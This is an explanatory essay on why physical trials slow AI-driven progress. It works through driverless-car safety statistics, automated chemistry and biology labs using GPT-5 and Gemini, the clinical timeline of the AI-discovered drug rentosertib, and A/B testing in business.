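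The first factor has to come from real roads, at least at first. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that tries to estimate both by generating traffic situations about as often as they occur in reality. In around 6,000 runs, the open-source driving software Autoware Universe crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. Such a test can reject a bad system, but approving a good one is much harder because the simulated traffic would have to be accurate about events that happen once in millions of miles. The test also gave the software the true position of every object, so it couldn't reveal failures of the cameras or other sensors.

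Engineers can also replay recorded drives through new software to see where it would have acted differently. When a test driver has taken over, the engineers can work out whether the car would have crashed without the intervention. Replay uses real sensor data, so it largely avoids the sim-to-real gap in the software's input. But the people in a recording can't react to anything the new software does differently. If it brakes a second earlier, the recorded cyclist behind the car carries on as before, and from then on the engineers need a model of what the cyclist would have done.

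Near misses and minor bumps are surrogate outcomes for deaths. They are common, so a change in their rate shows up quickly, but they are a good guide only if serious crashes rise and fall with them. Waymo's serious crashes fell by more than its injury crashes did. If both had fallen by 82%, there would have been about ten serious crashes instead of three. A different system could have fewer minor crashes than human drivers but more deaths.

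Some problems became known only once the cars were in service. In Austin, Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times between the start of the school year and late January 2026, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The company had recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December to correct the software, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, lists two further reports from January. In one, a remote agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer to a prompt from the car, which then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were out, though nobody was hurt.

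Failures can also hit many cars at once. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that many Waymos blocked the streets during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, and that the company had to suspend its service for a time. The rule of three treats every mile as an independent trial, so a hundred million miles without a failure give little reassurance about an event that affects the whole fleet.

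### Why it took so long

The public driverless service in Phoenix opened eleven years after Google's project began, and six years later the service still operated in only 14 American cities. The delay had several causes, though people often cite it to argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can advance.

Technical difficulty probably explains most of the delay before 2020. Arizona placed few restrictions on driverless cars and Google had plenty of money, yet the cars still needed somebody ready to take over. Part of the difficulty remains, since remote agents still help the cars in unusual situations.

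The danger of errors made the technical problem much harder. A chatbot that gets one answer in a thousand wrong can be a successful product, and its developer can improve it while people use it, but a car that makes a dangerous mistake every thousand miles can't carry passengers without a safety driver. A single accident can also end a company, leaving it no chance to try again. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a robotaxi belonging to Waymo's rival Cruise. Alvarez cites the industry veteran Brad Templeton, who says that Cruise did not cause the first collision but that its handling of the aftermath, including what it told regulators, contributed to its shutdown.

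How much regulation delayed driverless cars is harder to estimate, because regulators mostly respond to the same dangers. California still required a trained driver behind the wheel when Kalra and Paddock wrote, which must have slowed some testing. But American regulators never demanded statistical proof about deaths before the first public ride. If they had, there would probably be no service, since only a large service could drive enough miles to provide that proof. Kalra and Paddock instead recommended pilot projects, with rules that change as evidence comes in.

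The main obstacle to a long test was that test drivers prevent the failures the test is meant to count, but without them the cars must already be safe. Money was a smaller obstacle. At 25 miles per hour, 275 million miles take 11 million hours, so at an illustrative $30 an hour the test drivers would cost $330 million. With 10,000 cars instead of 100, the driving would take less than seven weeks. Money matters more for expansion, because each new city needs cars, maps and support staff, and Hubbard reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger.

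Car safety trials were slow long before cars had AI. Scanlon and colleagues give the example of airbags, which inventors proposed in the 1950s and General Motors first sold in the early 1970s. Early designs could injure or kill people who were sitting badly, and engineers could correct them only as real crashes revealed their faults. By 2009 airbags had killed an estimated 320 people in the United States, and by 2017 they had saved about 50,000.

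Waiting also leads to deaths, as about 108 people died on American roads each day in 2024. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. That is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it still requires evidence that the cars are slightly safer. Demonstrating a 20% lower death rate would take 11 billion miles of driving.

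## Automated laboratories in chemistry and biology

A failed trial is usually less serious for a chemist than for a car company. A mixture that produces nothing wastes a small amount of chemicals, and the next trial starts in a clean tube. Laboratory trials are still slow, because someone has to measure out the ingredients, wait for the reaction, analyse the product and decide what to try next, and the work stops when that person goes home at night.

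In an automated laboratory, machines do most of the experimental work. In a closed loop, a program proposes a batch of experiments, robots run them and measure the results, and the program uses the results to choose the next batch. The University of Chicago's *Fully automated lab system learns to grow materials on its own* describes such a loop for the thin metal films used in electronics. Researchers usually spend months adjusting the temperature, composition and timing to find a recipe that works.

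### Choosing the next experiment

A mixture with 20 ingredients, each at one of three concentrations, has 3.5 billion possible versions. Robots can't try them all, so the program has to choose well. A common method is Bayesian optimisation. It uses the experiments done so far to predict the result of each untested one, and estimates how far off each prediction might be. It then picks experiments whose predicted results are promising or very uncertain, because an uncertain one may turn out to be excellent.

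Suppose a furnace can run at 600 to 1,000 °C, and three experiments gave yields of 20% at 600 °C, 60% at 800 °C and 40% at 1,000 °C. A very simple model predicts the yields in between by drawing straight lines between these points. Its uncertainty, u, grows with the distance from the tested temperatures:

u = √(2ab / (a + b))

Here a and b are the distances in degrees to the nearest tested temperature on either side, and the 2 reflects how quickly the researchers expect the yield to change. The program scores each option by adding twice the uncertainty to the predicted yield, which gives roughly the best yield that option could plausibly have.

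| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 °C | 30 | 8.7 | 47.3 |
| 700 °C | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| 750 °C | 50 | 8.7 | 67.3 |
| 850 °C | 55 | 8.7 | 72.3 |
| 900 °C | 50 | 10 | 70 |
| 950 °C | 45 | 8.7 | 62.3 |

The next experiment is therefore at 850 °C. If it yields 70%, the score for 900 °C rises to 76.3, and the program tries that next. If it yields only 45%, the score for 900 °C falls to 59.7, and the program tries 750 °C instead. Researchers choose how much weight to give uncertainty. If the program had multiplied the uncertainty by five instead of two, it would have started with 900 °C.

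Versions used in practice handle many ingredients at once, allow for noisy measurements and can choose a whole batch for each round. But the basic method includes no knowledge of chemistry. It treats temperature as just a number, so it needs trials to find what any chemist already knows. A language model might already contain that knowledge.

### A cheaper way to make proteins

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and collect the molecular machinery that builds proteins. They then add DNA that encodes the desired protein, along with sugars, salts and other ingredients. The best recipe is hard to find because the ingredients interact.

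In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston. The model's task was to lower the cost per gram of a protein whose green glow makes it easy for an instrument to measure how much each mixture produces. The robots mixed the ingredients in plates with 384 wells. Each plate held four copies each of 78 mixtures, plus comparison samples.

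| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 had no data and relied on its general knowledge |
| 2 | 32 | Results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | Some extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Internet access, analysis tools and a paper on the previous record; better DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | Results of round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | Experts' criteria for selecting among GPT-5's designs |

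The six rounds tested 29,527 mixtures in six months, and the last three rounds took only two of those months. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

It is unclear how much GPT-5 contributed to this result. Performance jumped in round 4, just after Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the cell extract, and just as the model gained access to the internet and the record-holders' paper. Before it received the paper, though, the model had already suggested several ingredients that turned out to be important in the record recipe. A fairer test would compare GPT-5 with Bayesian optimisation using the same robots, ingredients and number of plates.

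In its notes on the first plates, GPT-5 pointed out that results for copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40%. Staff changed some of the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. By Lehr's rule, detecting a 20% difference between two mixtures takes 64 wells of each if the variation is 40%, but only 12 if it is 17%. Four wells per mixture were still too few, so some mixtures must have looked good by luck. The team retested the most promising ones in larger containers.

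These retests also showed that a tiny well is an imperfect substitute for a test tube, where the mixture gets more oxygen. The mixture with the lowest cost in tubes produced 3.04 grams per litre in them but only 0.29 in the wells. Another produced 2.77 in tubes and 0.78 in the wells. The difference between the two tube results was within the measurement error, but the well results were little help in ranking the best mixtures. Robots made the quick well trials possible, while people ran the tube tests by hand.

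GPT-5 made few serious mistakes. A checking program rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out, and only two of the 480 plates that were run were badly flawed. On one of them, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the wells, so they made no protein.

The improved recipe may not work as well for other proteins. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the result covers one protein and one cell-free system. The team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins and detected nine, six of them in large enough amounts to see on a standard laboratory gel.

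At the previous record's $1,676 per litre, the ingredients for one trial, a 20-microlitre well, cost about three cents, the same as five practice games for AlphaZero at the rental rate used earlier. The plates, robots and staff cost extra, but Smith and colleagues say that supplies, rather than people, account for most of the cost of experiments in such a laboratory.

### Semiconductors that grew at the first attempt

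Ginkgo's robots ran thousands of trials to make up for gaps in GPT-5's knowledge. Haozhe Wang's laboratory at Duke University used AI to avoid most of the trials. The laboratory grows two-dimensional semiconductors, crystals one layer thick that may be useful in future chips. Researchers vaporise the ingredients in a furnace, and the vapours react on a hot surface to form a thin film. The temperature, gas flow and timing all have to be right, and a published recipe often fails in a different furnace.

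Schmidgall (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think adapted recipes to the laboratory's equipment within minutes. The laboratory then grew single layers of three semiconductors (molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide), each on the first attempt. Wang's students had expected to spend months on further reading and tests, according to 孙 (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, a Chinese article about the project.

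Kang Wenbin, a researcher at City University of Hong Kong quoted in the article, says that conventional automated laboratories use Bayesian optimisation and rely on experiments to find an answer, whereas Gemini drew on prior knowledge of the process. If the result holds up, Kang expects an enormous difference in efficiency.

Three successes are little evidence for that. Even if each material counts as an independent trial, three out of three is compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. Other researchers had already grown all three materials, so Gemini had plenty of published recipes to start from.

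Growing a less familiar material, an MXene, took Wang's laboratory more work. MXenes are layered materials that combine a metal with carbon or nitrogen. The usual starting chemical, titanium tetrachloride, is toxic and reacts violently with air. The AI suggested hexachloroethane, a powder that is much easier to handle, and generated more than 200 recipes. The researchers ran about 25 experiments before they saw a signal characteristic of the material, and they still have to confirm its atomic structure.

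Twenty-five experiments are far fewer than 200 but still far more than one. GPT-6 Astra could learn ARC-AGI-3 games from few actions partly because it already knew about keys and mazes, and Gemini likewise seems to have saved the most trials where it had the most relevant information to start with. But much laboratory skill is never published, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* says that language models lack this kind of skill, such as knowing how to get a line of cells to grow.

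Wang doesn't call the process a full closed loop, because people remained important throughout. Each material had only one furnace run, so there was little opportunity for results to guide another run. Relying on people also matters less when a project needs one trial instead of thousands.

### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

The A-Lab in Berkeley comes closer to the closed loop. Its robots mix powders, bake them and identify the products by X-ray diffraction, which measures how a crystal scatters X-rays. An AI system interprets the measurements and proposes what to make next. In 2023 the laboratory's researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials by itself within days.

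The robots had made materials quickly, but other scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The journal later published a correction, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026).

Two metals in a crystal may be arranged regularly or distributed at random over the same positions. The two versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns, particularly if the metals scatter X-rays about equally. A program looking for a new, regular crystal might therefore mistake a known, irregular one for it.

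The automatic check in a laboratory is a measurement that people may have to interpret, unlike the result from a proof checker. A mistaken identification is particularly harmful in a closed loop because the program will plan its next experiments around it. Running the loop faster then produces more results that somebody has to check by hand.

### The delays that remain

Automation removes much of the waiting. Robots can mix samples through the night, and a program can analyse a plate and design the next one in minutes. Sisson reports that the A-Lab now runs its cycle of experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *First-ever autonomous material synthesis by pulsed laser deposition* gives a speed-up of 10 to 100 times for growing thin films of another semiconductor, tungsten diselenide.

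The chemistry itself takes as long as before. At Ginkgo, the mixtures usually had to sit at 30 °C for 20 hours. Before that, technicians had to grow bacteria to make the cell extract, starting with an overnight culture.

Six 20-hour periods add up to only five days, but the project took six months. Much of the remaining time presumably went into preparing and running hundreds of plates, obtaining ingredients and improving the procedure. When other projects were using the robots, plates waited for up to 30 hours instead of 20. The team also never tested several enzymes that GPT-5 suggested, because it couldn't buy most of them.

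A spilled sample or a jammed rack can also stop the A-Lab in the middle of the night, and its robots can't always restart themselves. A graduate student then gets a message, checks the laboratory's cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button.

Across the whole project, Ginkgo's laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, including some outside the six main rounds. It averaged roughly 1,400 mixtures a week. AlphaZero played 1,360 games of chess a second, so it completed about as many trials in a second as the laboratory did in a week.

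The difference in rounds is larger still. In its faster final phase, the laboratory completed one round about every three weeks. AlphaZero adjusted its network 700,000 times in nine hours, or about 22 times a second. If each adjustment counts as a round, at that rate it would complete nearly 40 million in the time the laboratory took for one.

Better automation could narrow this gap, but only slightly. If everything except the 20-hour wait took no time, the laboratory could complete eight rounds a week. That would be more than 20 times its recent pace but still over a million times slower than AlphaZero. To go faster, the researchers would have to speed up the reaction or find an early measurement that predicts its final result. They did incubate some plates for only six hours, with shaking, when the usual equipment wasn't available.

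These experiments also suit robots best. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, says in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that laboratories can still automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate, and trials in patients take even longer. Automated laboratories can also be too expensive for many researchers.

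### More ideas than experiments

AI can speed up reading, analysis and planning in any laboratory with an internet connection, whether or not it has robots. If a group thinks of ten experiments a week and can run eight, its list of untested ideas grows by two a week. If AI doubles the number of ideas to twenty but the group can still run only eight experiments, the list grows by twelve a week.

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

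Hall reports that about 44% also said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as collecting data or running physical experiments. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking the AI's work. Codreanu told Hall that how much work this takes depends on the field. To check a prediction of what a protein does, for example, somebody has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

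The survey is good evidence that many scientists feel short of experiments rather than ideas. With 637 answers, the margin of error is only about four percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the difference between 41% and 25%. But this calculation assumes a random sample, and the scientists came from online panels, which may attract people who use AI a lot.

The answers also don't show that AI caused the backlogs. A laboratory that lost a technician or had its budget cut would accumulate untested ideas too. People are not very good at estimating how much time a tool saves them, and the hours saved don't measure whether their discoveries improved.

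A long backlog can be an advantage. A chemist with 200 recipes and time to test 25 is better off than one with 25 recipes, provided the chemist or the AI can tell which are worth trying. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can improve this choice, even when physical experiments limit the pace of research, by comparing past results with proposed hypotheses on a scale no individual could match. If it does, a laboratory could make more discoveries with the same number of experiments, even as its backlog grew.

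A randomized trial could measure this better than a survey. It would give AI tools to some laboratories at random and compare how many experiments each group completed and how many of their findings other laboratories could reproduce. The trial would take years, and by the end the AI tools would be out of date.

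## A drug trial that takes years: rentosertib

Robots can test more than a thousand mixtures a week, but it can take months or years to see whether a drug helps patients. AI sped up the early work on rentosertib, a drug from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, but the rest has gone at the usual pace. The project began around August 2019, and the company hopes for approval in September 2030.

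Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs until the patient can hardly breathe. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the decline but don't reverse it.

### Finding the target and the molecule

Most drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, called the target. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's software chose one. The software combined data on gene activity in patients' lungs with maps of how proteins interact and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records, then ranked a protein called TNIK first among the possible targets. Scientists had already linked TNIK to processes that cause scarring, but nobody had tried to treat this disease by blocking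 it.

A second program designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. Chemists made the most promising ones and found that they attached tightly to TNIK but dissolved poorly and broke down too fast in tests with liver extracts. Later versions fixed both problems. In mice with scarred lungs, the higher doses reduced the scarred area by more than 75%.

Getting from the first idea to a drug candidate took just under 18 months and about $2.6 million, according to Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022). Insilico Medicine (2026) said in its announcement of the Phase 3 trial that this stage usually takes two and a half to four years.

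### What each phase tests

Drugs normally go through three phases of human trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these typical figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Phase | Main question | People | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20–100 | Several months | 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
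| 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

Eight healthy volunteers in Australia took a tiny dose of rentosertib in November 2021. Phase 1 began three months later and tested the drug on 78 healthy people in New Zealand. Researchers gave the first group 10 milligrams and worked up to 120 in later groups. Raising the dose in steps takes time, but it puts only a few people at risk if a dose turns out to be harmful.

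Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports the Phase 2a trial, in which 71 patients at 22 sites in China took one of three doses of rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 who took the placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 millilitres. Side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, and few were serious. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium among the side effects.

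The result is promising but uncertain. By the published margins of error, the true difference between the two groups could be anywhere from about zero to 240 millilitres. The 60-milligram group also had the best result of the three treatment groups, so luck may have helped it. Lung measurements are noisy, and two patients' readings changed by more than 600 millilitres between screening and the start of treatment. By Lehr's rule of thumb, a trial needs about 37 patients per group to detect a difference of 119 millilitres reliably, twice as many as this one had.

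Phase 3 is meant to settle the question. In it, 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. If half of them get the placebo and results vary as much as before, the trial can detect a difference of about 57 millilitres. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose. If all goes to plan, approval will follow about four years later.

### Where the eleven years go

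The table combines the company's past dates with the planned dates from Proffitt (2026), *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. The Phase 2a dates come from Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and molecule | August 2019 – February 2021 | 18 |
| Laboratory and animal tests | February – November 2021 | 9 |
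| First human dose and Phase 1 | November 2021 – April 2023 | 17 |
| Phase 2a | April 2023 – August 2024 | 16 |
| Preparing for Phase 3 | August 2024 – September 2026 | 25 |
| Recruiting for Phase 3 | September 2026 – November 2028 | 26 |
| Final follow-up and first results | November 2028 – December 2029 | 13 |
| Application and approval | December 2029 – September 2030 | 9 |

If AI had found rentosertib instantly, approval would come in March 2029 instead of September 2030. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that AI speeds up the search for a candidate, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

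Waiting for the drug to act takes only about 15 of the 133 months, since each patient takes it for 12 weeks in Phase 2a or 52 weeks in Phase 3. Recruitment takes much longer because the disease is rare and the trial only accepts people over 40 with reduced lung capacity. Insilico expects to need about 50 sites, so each will enrol one patient every four months on average.

Doubling the number of sites could in principle save 13 months, about as much as AI saved at the start on a cautious estimate. But every site needs a contract, trained staff and monitoring. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), the investor Bijan Salehizadeh doubts that the AI tools now in development will help much with this work, and expects them to handle easier tasks, such as statistics and writing documents for regulators.

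### Why cost estimates disagree

Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, cites an estimate that developing a drug costs $2.6 billion and takes up to 15 years. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate of $670.8 million and 10.8 years for the three phases of cancer trials. The lower estimate excludes everything before human trials, and the two also cover different drugs and use different counting methods.

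Suppose human trials cost $50 million per candidate and one candidate in ten succeeds. A company then spends $500 million for each approved drug. If that money is tied up for an average of eight years and could have earned 10% a year elsewhere, the cost rises to $1.07 billion. Economists call this the capitalised cost, and it grows with delay even when nobody is doing any work.

Insilico compared its $2.6 million with a typical $430 million for the work before human trials, or over $1 billion once the cost of capital is included. The comparison is probably unfair, because industry averages like these usually include the cost of failed projects, while Insilico's figure covers one project that went well.

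The success rate also depends on how it is counted. Multiplying the FDA's three percentages gives 6–7%, while Beasley (2026), in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, reports that regulators approve around 12% of candidates, a share that has hardly changed in decades. The rate for cancer drugs is below 5%. Beasley also reports that the industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials.

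### Faster discovery or fewer failures

AI could also reduce the number of failed trials. Suppose that of ten candidates, three fail in Phase 1, five in Phase 2 and one in Phase 3, which leaves one approved drug. The table shows what happens if AI can recognise some of the failures in advance.

| Candidates rejected before human trials | Phase 1 trials | Phase 2 trials | Phase 3 trials | Approved drugs |
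|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| The three that would fail in Phase 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| The five that would fail in Phase 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Rejecting the five Phase 2 failures raises the success rate from one in ten to one in five and cuts the number of trials per approved drug from 19 to 9. The successful drug still takes just as long to test, but the money and patients that the failures would have used can go to trials of other drugs. A company that can afford to test only one candidate at a time would also save years, since it would reach a successful one sooner.

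Some companies already try to predict failures by running trials on simulated patients, which takes a month or less. Beasley reports that one of them, BioinvestGPT, predicted in July that a muscular dystrophy drug from Novartis would bring no significant benefit. The drug failed its late-stage trial that September. The company's record of five correct predictions out of six is encouraging, but someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in nine.

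### How AI-discovered drugs have fared

So far, AI seems to have reduced failures mainly in Phase 1, where avoiding a failure saves the least money. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* cites a count by Jayatunga and colleagues, in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase 1 but only four of ten in Phase 2, which is about the normal rate for the industry.

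Even the Phase 1 advantage is uncertain. The success rate comes from only 24 drugs, so the true rate could be as low as 68%, slightly below the FDA's figure for all drugs. Bender and colleagues, cited in the review of cancer drugs, also point out that most AI projects work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The Phase 2 rate is even less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

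There is good reason to expect more improvement in Phase 1 than in Phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, which AI can design to be safe and easy to absorb. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, so even a perfectly designed molecule will fail if the target is wrong. Rentosertib is a more demanding test of AI than most of these drugs because AI also chose its target.

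Several other candidates have failed or stalled. Bilodeau reports that Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, never got past an early trial. Recursion's REC-994 showed limited benefit, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that the developers of DSP-1181 dropped it after Phase 1 even though it appeared safe.

As of October 2026 the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug. AIAIAI.FYI expects the FDA to decide on the closest candidate, zasocitinib, in early 2027. People disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered, because its designers combined machine learning with physics simulations. Primack and Rychlewski quote a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited".

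That is a fair description of the results so far, but they come from far weaker AI systems than today's. Insilico had designed rentosertib's molecule by early 2021. At the same pace, a molecule designed now would finish Phase 2a in mid-2030. Until then, we can learn little from trials about whether the latest models choose better targets.

### Quick measurements in place of slow outcomes

Patients with lung scarring care most about how long and how well they live. A trial would need more people or more years to record enough deaths to compare survival, so Insilico measures lung capacity instead. Lung capacity matters to patients in itself, but it is a surrogate outcome when used to predict survival.

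A good surrogate can shorten a trial by years. In the mid-1990s American regulators approved new HIV drugs partly because they reduced the amount of virus in the blood. That reduction can be measured within weeks, while AIDS can take years to develop. The drugs did save lives. The American death rate from HIV fell by 47% between 1996 and 1997.

Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared these drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. A surrogate such as irregular heartbeats can predict who will die and still be a bad guide to treatment, because a drug may improve the surrogate while doing harm in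 some other way.

Insilico has also looked for earlier signs of benefit than a change in lung capacity. In Phase 2a, levels of a blood protein involved in making scar tissue fell most in the patients whose lungs improved most. Researchers could measure this protein early in a future trial, but they would first have to show that patients reliably benefit from drugs that lower it.

### Adaptive trials and faster approval

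An adaptive trial changes as results come in, under rules the researchers set beforehand. They might drop a dose that isn't working or stop early if the answer is clear. RECOVERY, a British trial that added and dropped Covid-19 treatments, enrolled its first patients in March 2020. By June it had shown that the cheap steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Checking the results repeatedly increases the risk of a false positive. Five checks at the usual 5% threshold raise it to about 14%, so researchers must require stronger evidence at each check.

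RECOVERY had thousands of patients and counted deaths within 28 days. Adapting a trial partway through is much less useful when each patient's results take a year. If rentosertib's Phase 3 trial recruits steadily, about 250 of its 320 patients will have enrolled by the time the first 100 have completed their 52 weeks, leaving only about 70 to enroll under any changes.

Regulators can also shorten the wait by accepting weaker evidence at first. Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval process has allowed drugs for serious diseases onto the market based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company then has to confirm the benefit in a further trial. Some companies were slow to do so, and a law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that the trial be under way before it approves the drug.

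Beasley reports that around the start of October 2026, American health regulators announced new measures to speed up trials. A federal official said the measures might allow companies to use predictive AI in clinical development. Faster paperwork alone would save little time for rentosertib, since its plan allows only six months between application and approval. Regulators could save more time by accepting smaller or shorter trials, but they would then approve more drugs that don't work.

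### Ageing

Zhavoronkov ultimately wants to treat ageing, and Proffitt reports that he considers TNIK a possible target. Insilico says its laboratory findings don't establish rentosertib as an anti-ageing therapy. Showing that any drug slows ageing would take far longer than a trial for lung disease.

Suppose a drug lowers the yearly risk of death among 70-year-olds from 2% to 1.8%. By Lehr's rule, a five-year trial would need about 15,000 people in each group to detect the difference, while a ten-year trial would need about 8,000. Enrolling more people can therefore shorten the trial. But if the drug works only when people start taking it at 40, a five-year trial can't show whether they live longer, however many people enroll.

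Researchers hope to use ageing clocks as a surrogate. These are programs that estimate a person's biological age from blood proteins or chemical marks on DNA. A drug might slow such a clock within months, but the clock could mislead doctors as irregular heartbeats did. To check whether the clock is reliable, researchers would have to follow people on the drug long enough to see whether they live longer.

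## Online tests and one-off decisions in business

Business has some of the cheapest trials outside games and some of the most expensive. An online shop can test a new payment page on thousands of people in a day and learn within minutes whether each visitor has bought anything, while a drug company waits a year for each patient's result. But the shop's owners may decide only once whether to merge with a rival.

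### Splitting visitors between two versions

An A/B test is a randomized trial on a website or app. Software randomly assigns each visitor to the existing version (A) or a changed one (B) and records what the visitor does. Apart from chance, the two groups differ only in the version they see, so a difference in behavior too large to be chance must come from the change.

Suppose 5% of visitors buy something, and the company hopes that a simpler payment page will raise this to 5.25%. The variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and the difference is 0.0025. By Lehr's rule, the test needs 16 × 0.0475 / 0.0025² = 121,600 visitors in each group, or 243,200 in all. How long that takes depends on how busy the site is:

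| Visitors a day | Time to detect a rise from 5% to 5.25% | Smallest rise detectable in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 6 hours | 5% to 5.02% |
| 10,000 | 24 days | 5% to 5.23% |
| 500 | 16 months | 5% to 6.04% |

Busy sites usually run a test for a week or more, even when they have enough visitors to finish sooner, because people shop differently at weekends. A small shop with few visitors can detect only large improvements, which are rare.

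These trials cost very little because the visitors were coming anyway. The main expense is lost sales if B turns out worse. If B lowered the share of visitors who buy to 4.5%, the company would lose about 608 sales during the test and could then switch everybody back to A.

By 2017 Microsoft, Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook and Google each ran more than 10,000 such tests a year. Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's experimentation team, has published many of its results. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse. At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, only 10–20% succeeded, because earlier tests had already found many of the easy improvements.

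When so few ideas work, some of the apparent successes are flukes. If 10 ideas in 100 help and the other 90 do nothing, tests with 80% power will find eight of the ten. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of the 90 useless ideas will also look like improvements. Roughly one in five apparent improvements is therefore false, and a company that cares about a result should repeat the test.

People also underrate good ideas. In 2012 a Bing employee suggested making the headlines of advertisements longer. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and nobody worked on it for over six months, until an engineer spent a few days building it. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in *Introduction and Motivation*, stress that measures of user experience didn't get significantly worse. This mattered because any site can raise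 its revenue for a while by covering its pages in ads.

### Where cheap tests stop working

A/B tests measure what people do within days, but companies mostly care about what they do over years. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), by Kohavi and other Microsoft researchers, describes another Bing experiment, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the ads had become more useful than the results. Bing therefore also counts how often users come back. This is a better sign of satisfaction, but it changes so little that detecting a change takes far more users.

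Advertisers have trouble measuring even short-run effects, because purchases vary so much from person to person. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large experiments with American retailers and stockbrokers. Most of the experiments reached millions of people, yet the median confidence interval for the return on the money spent was over 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser with a typical result could not tell a campaign that lost half the money spent on it from one that made a healthy profit.

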